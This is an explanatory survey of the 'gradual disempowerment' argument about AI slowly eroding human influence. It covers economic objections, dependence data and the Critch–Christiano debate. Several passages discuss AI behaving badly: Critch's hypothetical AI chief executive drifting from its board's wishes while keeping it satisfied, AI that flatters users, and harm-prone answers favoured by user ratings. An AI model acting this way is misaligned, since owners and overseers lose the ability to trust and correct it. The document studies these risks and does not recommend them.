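Some people don't mind the relative case. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity's relative wealth, status and decision-making decline without major violence or catastrophe, and people keep their legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues take a much darker view of where the absolute case leads. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they compare people in it to "cattle in an industrial farm", because decisions about their lives would no longer involve them.

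### Fixing one loss by deepening another

People use their influence in one area to defend it in others, so losing it in one makes it harder to keep in the rest. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If this wins them looser rules, they can replace more workers and earn more. People may find it harder to organise against these companies if they also get their news and advice from the companies' AI systems.

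The obvious government response is to tax AI profits and pay people an income. Such a payment could cover the 36 dollars a day that the displaced worker was short in the earlier wage example. But someone who lives on a state payment can't look for another payer the way a worker who loses a job can look for another employer. The state also depends on that person less than it used to. Redistribution therefore solves the income problem but makes people rely more on their political influence just as that influence is weakening.

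*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals for distributing income by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce it. A basic income gives them very little, since they can only vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also owns shares and can vote as a shareholder, even in a firm that moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" goes further by giving the shares to individuals, who collect the dividends and vote the shares themselves.

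The most extreme idea Trammell and Ho consider is giving each citizen a device that can shut down some piece of valuable equipment. They know that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. But it would let people switch off capital the way strikers withdraw their labour, so it is an attempt to rebuild implicit alignment deliberately.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has also argued that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. She calls such catastrophes accumulative and contrasts them with sudden, "decisive" ones. In the scenario that Jedlička summarises, AI-related manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge. Each weakens the systems that society relies on, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

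The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a collapse. The economy could be growing quickly and the state running smoothly, but no longer for people's benefit. In that scenario a very efficient government could be a bad sign, whereas someone worried about Kasirzadeh's scenario would look for fragile systems and repair them. Kasirzadeh's account is closer to Christiano's, in which a war or cyberattack sets off failures that society can't recover from.

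Researchers sometimes merge Kasirzadeh's account with the disempowerment argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, as disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But the pathway it describes comes from the disempowerment argument. Widespread use of AI displaces workers, who can no longer afford to live, and the displacement itself is the key event. This leaves out the relative case, in which everyone can afford to live but has no influence.

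### Do societies serve only the people they need?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have kept serving human interests "only because" they need people to take part. Trammell and Ho think views like this may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour isn't worth much in the market, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such payments from continuing indefinitely. Taxpayers today support a legal system that punishes tax cheats, and wealthy owners could enforce taxes on one another in the same way after AI does most of the work.

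Pensioners are a good counterexample to "only", but a weaker one to the overall argument. They vote, they have working children, and most workers hope to be pensioners one day, which gives those workers a reason to support the system that an owner of robots wouldn't have. The evidence therefore shows that a society that needs most people will look after those it doesn't need, but not what a society would do if it needed hardly anyone. Trammell and Ho themselves understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than cooperation among the wealthy.

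An economy can also need people without serving them. Plantation owners needed enslaved people's labour and treated them appallingly. Whether workers could refuse to work seems to have mattered more than whether the economy needed them. Trammell and Ho mention an account of the Industrial Revolution that fits this, in which cities and literacy made it easier for large groups to strike, and elites granted political representation partly in response. On this account, implicit alignment is bargaining power, which people might be able to get without work, through shares, votes or control over electricity. That makes the danger look somewhat less inevitable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, though people would have to secure these other sources of power before losing the power their work gives them.

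### Oil states as a preview

Kulveit and colleagues' closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the same theme, applies the comparison to companies as well as governments. It describes rentier states as worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards, and predicts similar incentives for anyone whose income comes mostly from AI.

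Kuwait fits part of the argument. *Kuwait* (Al Khouri, 2008) called the country a classic rentier state, living on natural resources alone. Its citizens receive generous benefits, and in 2024 its ruler suspended the elected parliament, so people can lose political influence while remaining comfortable. But foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait, and they have no vote. The country depends more on their labour than on that of its citizens, yet they have less influence, which is the opposite of what implicit alignment predicts.

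Norway is the usual counterexample. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, quotes a writer whose best case for a world with labour-replacing AI is a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that resource money mostly entrenches the institutions a country already has. If AI income works the same way, the quality of each country's institutions when the money arrives would matter a great deal.

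Two or three countries can't settle this, because oil states also differ from other states in their history, neighbours and foreign backers, and oil may get the blame for some effects of those differences. The comparison also covers only revenue. Rentier governments still need human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those too, so the comparison could understate the danger. The evidence makes it plausible that a government which doesn't need its citizens' taxes will listen to them less, but it gives no reason to think that citizens would lose everything.

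### Whether owning capital would be enough

If AI does most of the work, most income will come from owning assets, and at the start people own all of them. Davidson's main economic objection is that people would keep owning them. Unpaid AI systems earn nothing for themselves, so all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems were paid, competition among copies might push their wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained.

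Beren Millidge, the blogger who complained that most discussion of AI assumes a singleton, had criticized this idea before the paper came out. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, so they were well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become minor or irrelevant in it.

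Millidge thinks they lost because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and newcomers built the factories. Buying a share of everything would have been hard then, and it still is. An index fund holds established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution happens in new ones that ordinary people can't invest in. As someone pointed out in a reply to Davidson's post, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

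He also has a mathematical argument. If the original owners let even a small fraction of new value leak to newcomers in each economic generation, their share shrinks geometrically. With a leak of $a$ per round, it is

$$(1-a)^n$$

after $n$ rounds. A leak of 1% halves the share in about 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that established owners today keep less than half of new value, and a leak of 50% would leave them with under 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

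The formula assumes that nothing flows back. If a fraction $b$ of the newcomers' holdings also returns to the original owners each round, through taxes for example, their share settles at

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If people lose 1% of their share each period and recover 1% of the rest, they keep half in the long run, and if they recover 4%, they keep 80%. Millidge is right that perfect capture is impossible, but people don't need it if they can still collect taxes.

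It also matters who the newcomers are. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were human beings with property rights, and the law gives AI systems none. Davidson sees no reason why competition would change this, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Leakage would then move wealth from some people to others. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would probably make inequality keep growing in favour of those who own AI investments. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* departs further from Millidge and expects labour-replacing AI to entrench those who are already powerful. This is plausible, because an industrialist could start with a small loan and his own talent, but talent would no longer help a human newcomer much. On these accounts most people lose their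 influence and a few keep a great deal. That would be terrible, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a different outcome, in which everybody loses influence.

Commenters on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* also disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived. Nobles made up around 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants now live on rents. Nobody had figures for what happened to the typical noble family, which the comparison needs.

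Millidge's strongest point is probably that owning a company doesn't guarantee control of it. Shareholders, especially those who own a little of everything, know far less about a company than its managers do and rarely tell them what to do. AI managers that think faster and coordinate better than any shareholder would widen that gap, and people might still own most of the economy after losing practical control of it. But shareholders do usually get paid. Millidge expects most people to live much better for a long time, and he thinks human political power would outlast economic power.

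*Keeping capital is the challenge* lists three assumptions behind living off investments: the investments will tend to gain value, their owner will know enough to choose them, and courts will protect them. An owner with no other income depends entirely on the courts. AIs might leave human property alone for the reasons Hanson gives, and a busy AI economy would need reliable property rights for its own trade. But most people have little property, so even perfect courts wouldn't help them without a large redistribution first.

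### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička thinks both gradual scenarios leave out revolt. Feedback in them only makes matters worse, while people in real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and fight back. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He imagines future politics divided between people whose living depends on AI companies and people whom AI has pushed aside. He also doubts that a single worldwide slide is likely, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

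Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent it from succeeding. The examples partly support both sides. The Luddites lost, but the screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed writers. This suggests that resistance gets much of its force from people's labour. But people tend to resist early, when the first jobs go and employers still need plenty of workers. Jedlička is therefore right that a smooth decline is unlikely, even if he can't show that the resistance would win. He offers his historical cases as aids to thinking, not as predictions.

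### Four kinds of remedy and no plan

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. People could measure how much influence they are losing, so that they notice in time. They could limit AI's influence, with a progressive tax on revenue from AI, a requirement for human oversight of important decisions, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. They could strengthen human influence, through faster and more representative democracy, AI systems whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that speak for individuals. Finally, researchers could study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values, which Kulveit and colleagues call ecosystem alignment.

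"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The paper's own argument explains much of the difficulty. A tax on AI makes people depend more on the state, unless the revenue buys them something they control. Required human oversight has the same problem as the bank that kept checking loans while its rivals stopped. Good AI delegates would help people notice and defend their interests, but only if the delegates were loyal to them. Ecosystem alignment barely exists as a research field so far.

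Davidson would put off most of this work. He argues that people will have time to understand a gradual problem and will know better what to do once it has started, whereas a sudden takeover leaves no second chance. That is a good reason not to design a detailed tax system for an economy nobody has seen, but it applies less well to rules about ownership. Millidge, who also wants to stop AI systems from becoming able to trade and support themselves independently, thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build such systems today. A ban would therefore cost businesses little now, but would be much harder to pass once some of them depended on such systems.

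## What data show about dependence on AI

Most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe hasn't happened yet, but researchers can already measure one part of it, dependence on AI. A person or institution depends on AI for a function if they couldn't perform it without AI, or couldn't perform it in time.

The length of an AI outage matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and the law gives it 30 days to settle each one. AI keeps up easily, but the remaining staff can settle only 200 a day by hand. If the AI fails and stays off, a claim that arrives on the second day waits about 8 days, and one that arrives on the tenth day waits about 40. The insurer can do without AI for a few days but not for months, unless it can find enough people who still know how to settle claims.

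Dependence is different from use, since a translator may save an hour a day with AI and still be able to do the job alone. It also differs from trust, because a firm can distrust a system that it can't operate without. Nor does dependence always mean losing influence, since people depend on electricity while voters and regulators still have some control over power companies. People can also lose influence without depending on AI, as when an employer replaces a clerk with AI that she has never used. Figures on dependence are therefore better evidence of how hard it would be to reverse a loss of influence than of whether the loss has begun.

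### The proposed measures and the missing index

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence in the economy, culture and politics separately. Little data is available for four of their main measures.

| Proposed measure | Does anyone collect it? | Nearest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series; national accounts don't separate income from AI | Labour's share of income |
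| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | No general series | Reports from single companies, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads |
| Share of widely read content that AI made | No regular series | Estimates of how much new computer code AI wrote |
| Complexity of law | Partly; legal scholars have measured US federal statutes | The length of laws and the number of cross-references |

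*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one of the estimates of AI's share of code, by Hoffmann and colleagues, which tracks that share over time and across users. The estimate counts what people publish, whereas the proposed measure is about what people read. A rise in the complexity of law wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because statutes were getting longer well before AI.

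Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, how common close relationships between people and AI are, and how much AI is involved in lobbying. Data on lobbying would be especially useful, because their argument relies on economic power turning into political power.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Deger Turan and others, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast recorded in August 2025 that Turan and others were trying to make a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", which would combine measures of dependence on AI. Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. No version of the index seems to have been published as of late 2026.

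Metaculus has a Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. Its forecasts include a possible fall in overall employment by 2035 and differ sharply from US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections. But these are predictions about jobs, while the index would have to measure how much influence people have already lost.

### What happens when people stop using AI

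The most direct way to test dependence on AI is to take it away, as happened when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those who belonged to an organisation showed no consistent change in overall activity, but they were briefly less likely to release new versions of their software.

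A later paper on the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), looked at experienced and less experienced programmers separately, but other researchers summarise its results in conflicting ways. According to *AI and jobs*, the less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the ban widened the gap in favour of the experienced. Whichever summary is right, few people had had time to become dependent on ChatGPT, which was only about four months old at the time.

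In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without them. They worked more slowly, put some tasks off until the study ended, gave up on others, and accepted worse writing. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. One student said she wouldn't have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she didn't think she could do it alone.

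That student depends on AI in the sense defined here, and her remark shows that the people who depend on AI most have the most reason to avoid voluntary tests. This problem probably also affected the largest withdrawal experiment, which included only people willing to stop using AI for 40 dollars a week.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users. Roughly half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two groups spent about the same time working. This is some evidence against widespread dependence, although the experiment didn't measure whether people got less done in the same hours.

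The two-week group also became less lonely than the other group. The difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was still there two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also met more people in person. In nearly 8% of the written comments, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have got from AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. The result fits the worry that people need one another less when AI can help instead, and suggests two weeks is enough to reverse some of the change.

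### Whether people lose the skill

Withdrawing AI does more damage if people have forgotten how to do the work, or never learned. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with fraction problems. One group solved twelve with GPT-5 available, then three more after the researchers removed it without warning. The other group worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and the other group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems.

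Part of that gap came from how the study excluded participants. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a check that weak participants could easily pass with AI. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before providing any AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

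A smaller effect remained, and it seems to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use it, though, so the two groups may have differed in motivation.

Cruces and colleagues found no such loss. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to analyse, a task resembling both a reading test and office work, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant greatly raised scores. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI, and those who had used it did no worse than the others. Among less educated participants, those who had used it did slightly better, by about 0.17 standard deviations.

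Cruces and colleagues asked about the problem that people had just worked on, which shows what they had taken in. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems, which is closer to testing whether they could carry on alone, so their results bear more directly on dependence. But Cruces and colleagues paid people for good answers, as an employer would, while Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers. In the Argentine study, people who used AI heavily did much better afterwards only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

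Some evidence comes from more realistic settings. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which school students practised maths with unrestricted AI and then did worse alone than students who had never had it. A version designed to guide students through the problems removed most of the harm. The paper also cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI at several medical centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This result is more worrying because the doctors were trained professionals doing their normal work. But the study wasn't an experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

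### What people hand over in conversation

People can also hand over their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. McCain and Sharma worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also written "Gradual Disempowerment". They used AI to rate each conversation, so that nobody had to read private chats, and looked for three kinds of potential harm:

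- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead someone to a false belief, for example by confirming that the government is stalking them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** someone leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** someone lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

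These figures are about potential, since one conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users, for instance, regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because many people wouldn't return to the chat to complain.

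In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The AI raters also made mistakes. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating within one level could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

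The study also rated reliance, which comes closest to dependence. A severe rating means that the user can't function without AI. Sharma and colleagues describe 3,850 conversations at the moderate or severe level. In about a quarter of them, the user had no real support from other people. But they could detect reliance only when users talked about it, so an accounts department that couldn't pay its staff without Claude would probably look like an ordinary technical user.

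Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, and most are no worse off. A lost skill matters much more if people need it to check the AI's work or to take over when it fails, as the insurer in the earlier example would.

AI can also change people's minds when someone uses it for that purpose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it more plausible that firms or governments could use AI to shape opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so on a large scale, or that the effect would last if rival campaigns used equally good AI.

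### Firms and young workers

Surveys of firms mostly measure whether they use AI, not how much they depend on it. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm that uses AI to draft a few emails counts the same as one that couldn't operate without it. Asking firms how long they could keep operating without access to AI would reveal much more about dependence. Firms could test their answers with drills like those in which hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail.

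The clearest warning in the job market concerns young people. In an update to their study of US employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title also includes the phrase "no widespread displacement".

AI may not be the only cause of the drop in junior hiring. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are in software, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022. Comparing younger and older workers at the same firms helps isolate AI's effect, because high interest rates affect the whole firm, but firms that cut back often stop hiring beginners first. Managers may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if it can't yet. Whatever the cause, hiring fewer beginners now means fewer experienced people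 later, including people who could take over when an AI system fails.

Labour's falling share of income is a weaker guide, because it doesn't show how much of any recent fall is due to AI.

### Which steps of the argument the data reach

Most of the data concern the first half of a claim by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI takes over human labour and thought. This has partly happened in programming, where the software company studied by He and colleagues accepted many more code changes without human review. The figures on young workers also suggest that AI is taking over human labour, but they could have other causes.

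There is almost no data on the second half of the claim, that people lose influence as a result. None of these studies measures whether a firm or government paid less attention to people after it adopted AI. The closest evidence is still the comparison with oil states, which is indirect.

Another claim is that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with potential for harm than to the average conversation, so training an AI simply to please users might make the problem worse. But when they used one of Anthropic's scoring models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the share of harmful answers changed little.

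The contrary evidence is strongest against the idea that people already can't go back to doing without AI. Most of it comes from individuals who gave up AI for a few days or weeks, often by choice. Institutions matter more to the argument, but none of these tests involved withdrawing AI from a whole firm, hospital or ministry.

Nobody has tested the claim that losses in one area speed up losses in another, and some versions of it can't be tested yet. For example, Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest once perhaps 30% or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to cause trouble, but no country has lost jobs to AI on anything near that scale.

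## Whether aligning each system would be enough

Many alignment researchers doubt that people could gradually lose their influence if every AI system faithfully served whoever it worked for. Someone with an honest adviser more capable than any human expert would hear about the danger early and have good help in stopping it. This is the main objection to the critics' transfer claim, that work on making one system safe doesn't carry over to other routes to catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

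1. Each AI system serves its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.
2. It can foresee a disaster, and it warns its principal.
3. Once warned, the principals can agree on a way to avoid the disaster.
4. So no disaster happens that all of them would dislike.

The conclusion doesn't extend to disasters that some principals would accept, or to people who have no AI working for them. But the argument requires little of the AI beyond loyalty and foresight. One commenter on the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* wrote that even a system that only follows orders would presumably say so if it saw that an order led to disaster, since failing to do so would be a clear design flaw.

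### Where a loyal firm would spend its money

Critch and Christiano debated this in 2021 in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They focused on Critch's "production web" scenario, in which automated firms trade with one another until they need nothing from people. Christiano granted that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but he couldn't see where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders. He argued that if food and oxygen ran short, an AI that served the shareholders would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He also asked why the firm's AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

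Critch replied by describing one company in more detail. At first the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop cutting meetings, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch agreed with Christiano that this is a bargaining failure, and said he should have used the term more often in the original stories.

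Christiano thought this chief executive was simply misaligned. If a system keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, he considers that a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. His arithmetic applies only if flaws build up without anyone finding and correcting them.

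Another commenter suggested that their real disagreement was about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could check the system properly in a couple of days, competition would be the main reason for skipping the check, and better institutions could restore it. If a proper check took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the fault would lie mostly in the system.

Critch's answer explains why supervision would decline, but it is less convincing about the story's ending. He said the machines' alignment would have slipped by the time people ran out of food and oxygen, because each board had accepted many small losses. If so, the systems that kill everyone no longer serve their owners, so the story doesn't show that loyal systems would be dangerous. It supports the more modest claim that competition may stop firms from keeping their AI aligned even when they know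 how.

A different commenter questioned Christiano's assumption that firms try to benefit their shareholders. Firms mostly try to raise their share price instead. Someone with a pension invested in a chemical company may also drink the water it pollutes. An AI that faithfully raised the share price could therefore harm the people who own the shares.

### What it costs to look after people

Christiano also doubted that competition would be strong enough to push people out. Anyone who spends money on human welfare has less to reinvest than a rival who spends nothing on it, so their share of the economy shrinks, but he thought it would shrink very slowly. He estimated that if the average saving rate were 99%, the share of a person who saved only 95% would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

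The loss may be even smaller than that. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the person's share is multiplied by

$$10{,}000^{\,95/99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

so it falls by about 31%. But the result is sensitive to the cost of looking after people. Someone who had to spend 20% on it, and so saved only 80%, would keep about 17% of their original share. Christiano thinks the real cost is tiny, and he notes that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers. He was more worried that blocs with different saving rates might go to war.

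Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve those values. A group that cares only about efficient business grows powerful inside one culture and makes that whole culture more productive. The other culture lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders meet and agree on limits.

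Christiano asked why this group would outgrow people who cared about human welfare but also invested their money. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to invest would be to copy the efficient group or buy into it, and that groups sharing one simple goal may cooperate better than groups with mixed goals, an idea he credited to Wei Dai. Christiano replied that the firms in the production web are competitors. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for nothing would lose business to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that cared about people could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why the efficient group would win.

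### Whether warned leaders would stop it

Another commenter thought governments would step in before people lost control. The United States, its allies and China produce a large part of the world's output, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, their leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. These few governments could then bargain, and they were rich enough to pay a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. The commenter compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where each leader is personally in danger, rather than to climate policy, where the harm is slower and falls on other people.

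This depends on only a few actors mattering, and the commenter said the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the superpowers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reached a similar view after a long discussion. It expects developers to be able to make AI follow a person's intentions, but concludes that people could survive multiple superintelligent systems under human control only if there were few, such as a handful run by a few governments.

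Critch was less optimistic. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humans went extinct this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single actor. By 2024 both estimates were much higher, although he had defined the outcomes somewhat differently. His opponent conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

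A third participant described how a war could start without disloyal AI or reckless leaders. Two countries hand military decisions to systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend automatic threats, believing them safe, and their leaders agree because the systems have been right about so much else. Then something triggers the threats. The commenter who trusted governments to step in replied that a system powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast this risk, and that leaders were unlikely to delegate so completely to a system that couldn't. The answer was that people might misjudge where a system is competent, and that good tests of its bargaining might exist only if researchers had already worked on cooperation between AI systems.

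Even accurate warnings may not produce a deal, because private information can stop loyal delegates from agreeing, as in the missed sale. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds a problem of trust between AI systems. One country's AI might have to inspect all the data and code behind another country's AI to check that it would keep a promise. The other country would refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass on its secrets, because it can't trust the inspector until someone has inspected that system too.

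One commenter on Critch's post replied that people with loyal AI could ask it to design better cooperators, and that the systems would have a reason to become cooperative themselves if they saw even a small chance of others doing the same. In a later forum discussion, someone pointed to a forecast in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one whose first duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. That might avoid the inspection problem, because neither country would have to hand over its existing systems, but both would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the new one.

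### Whom the AI works for

Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment reopened the argument in 2025. One participant claimed that gradual disempowerment would not threaten humanity's survival or future if developers solved single-system alignment. People would ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running things would lead, and reject it if the answer was total loss of human control. Shareholders and board members would want to keep their power, so they would be unlikely to let an AI run a company under a mission they could no longer change, which the participant called a "crazily disempowering move". If a few organisations did so anyway, the rest of the world could restrain them through the courts.

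This version of the argument doesn't depend on people coordinating, since the ordinary wish to hold on to power would keep at least some people in charge. It offers little reassurance to everyone else. The same participant thought it plausible that some people would use AI to seize power for themselves, and considered that a serious danger.

Kulveit answered that leaders have less control than this assumes. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institutions they lead and get status and money in return, mostly without noticing the exchange. He expects AI systems to serve firms and states in the same way, and thinks these institutions serve people less than they seem to. He also doubts that current AI is aligned to individual users, or that anyone seriously tries to make it so.

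In his example, a helpful, honest AI tells a user that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching. It offers advice on mental health instead. The user can do very little with the AI's warning.

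Kulveit also compares AI companies to the British tax authority, which collects money in the king's name. Its predecessors date back to about the thirteenth century, when the king could actually spend the revenue. People might similarly own AI companies on paper but have little say in what happens to the money. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne after he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining power more peacefully, partly because they had seen what happened to Charles and James. On this account, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than gradual disempowerment.

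Kulveit also argued that a government has no good choice of whom its AI should serve. If it serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that no person really made. If it serves the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship. But there are more than two options. Civil servants today follow a mixture of law, ministers' instructions and court rulings, and governments could try to design AI systems to do the same, though this would rely heavily on the law. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's own formal aims, such as protecting its people.

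Another defender of the paper replied with a model in which two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever is more powerful after a week survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other tells its AI to do this while keeping people in charge. The defender expected the first team to survive, with its people no longer in control. The participant on the other side asked why only one team could survive. If both can, the second team loses some of its share each week, and the outcome depends on how much keeping people in charge weakens the team, which Christiano and Critch had also disagreed about.

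The defender thought keeping people involved would be a large disadvantage because AI could simulate in seconds a meeting that takes people hours or weeks. But shareholders could keep their power without attending every meeting. They could let a loyal AI make nearly all the decisions, as long as they could still dismiss it and it warned them if they were about to lose that ability.

### Warnings that nobody wants to hear

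Davidson doubts most of the case for gradual disempowerment, but he tried to construct a version that could happen even if alignment were solved. In his scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and truthful ones make the industry look bad. Governments want AI that justifies their military and economic plans. Eventually even the companies' owners have no truthful system to consult, because they don't want to admit what they are selling. As a result, no AI warns people when they are about to lose control.

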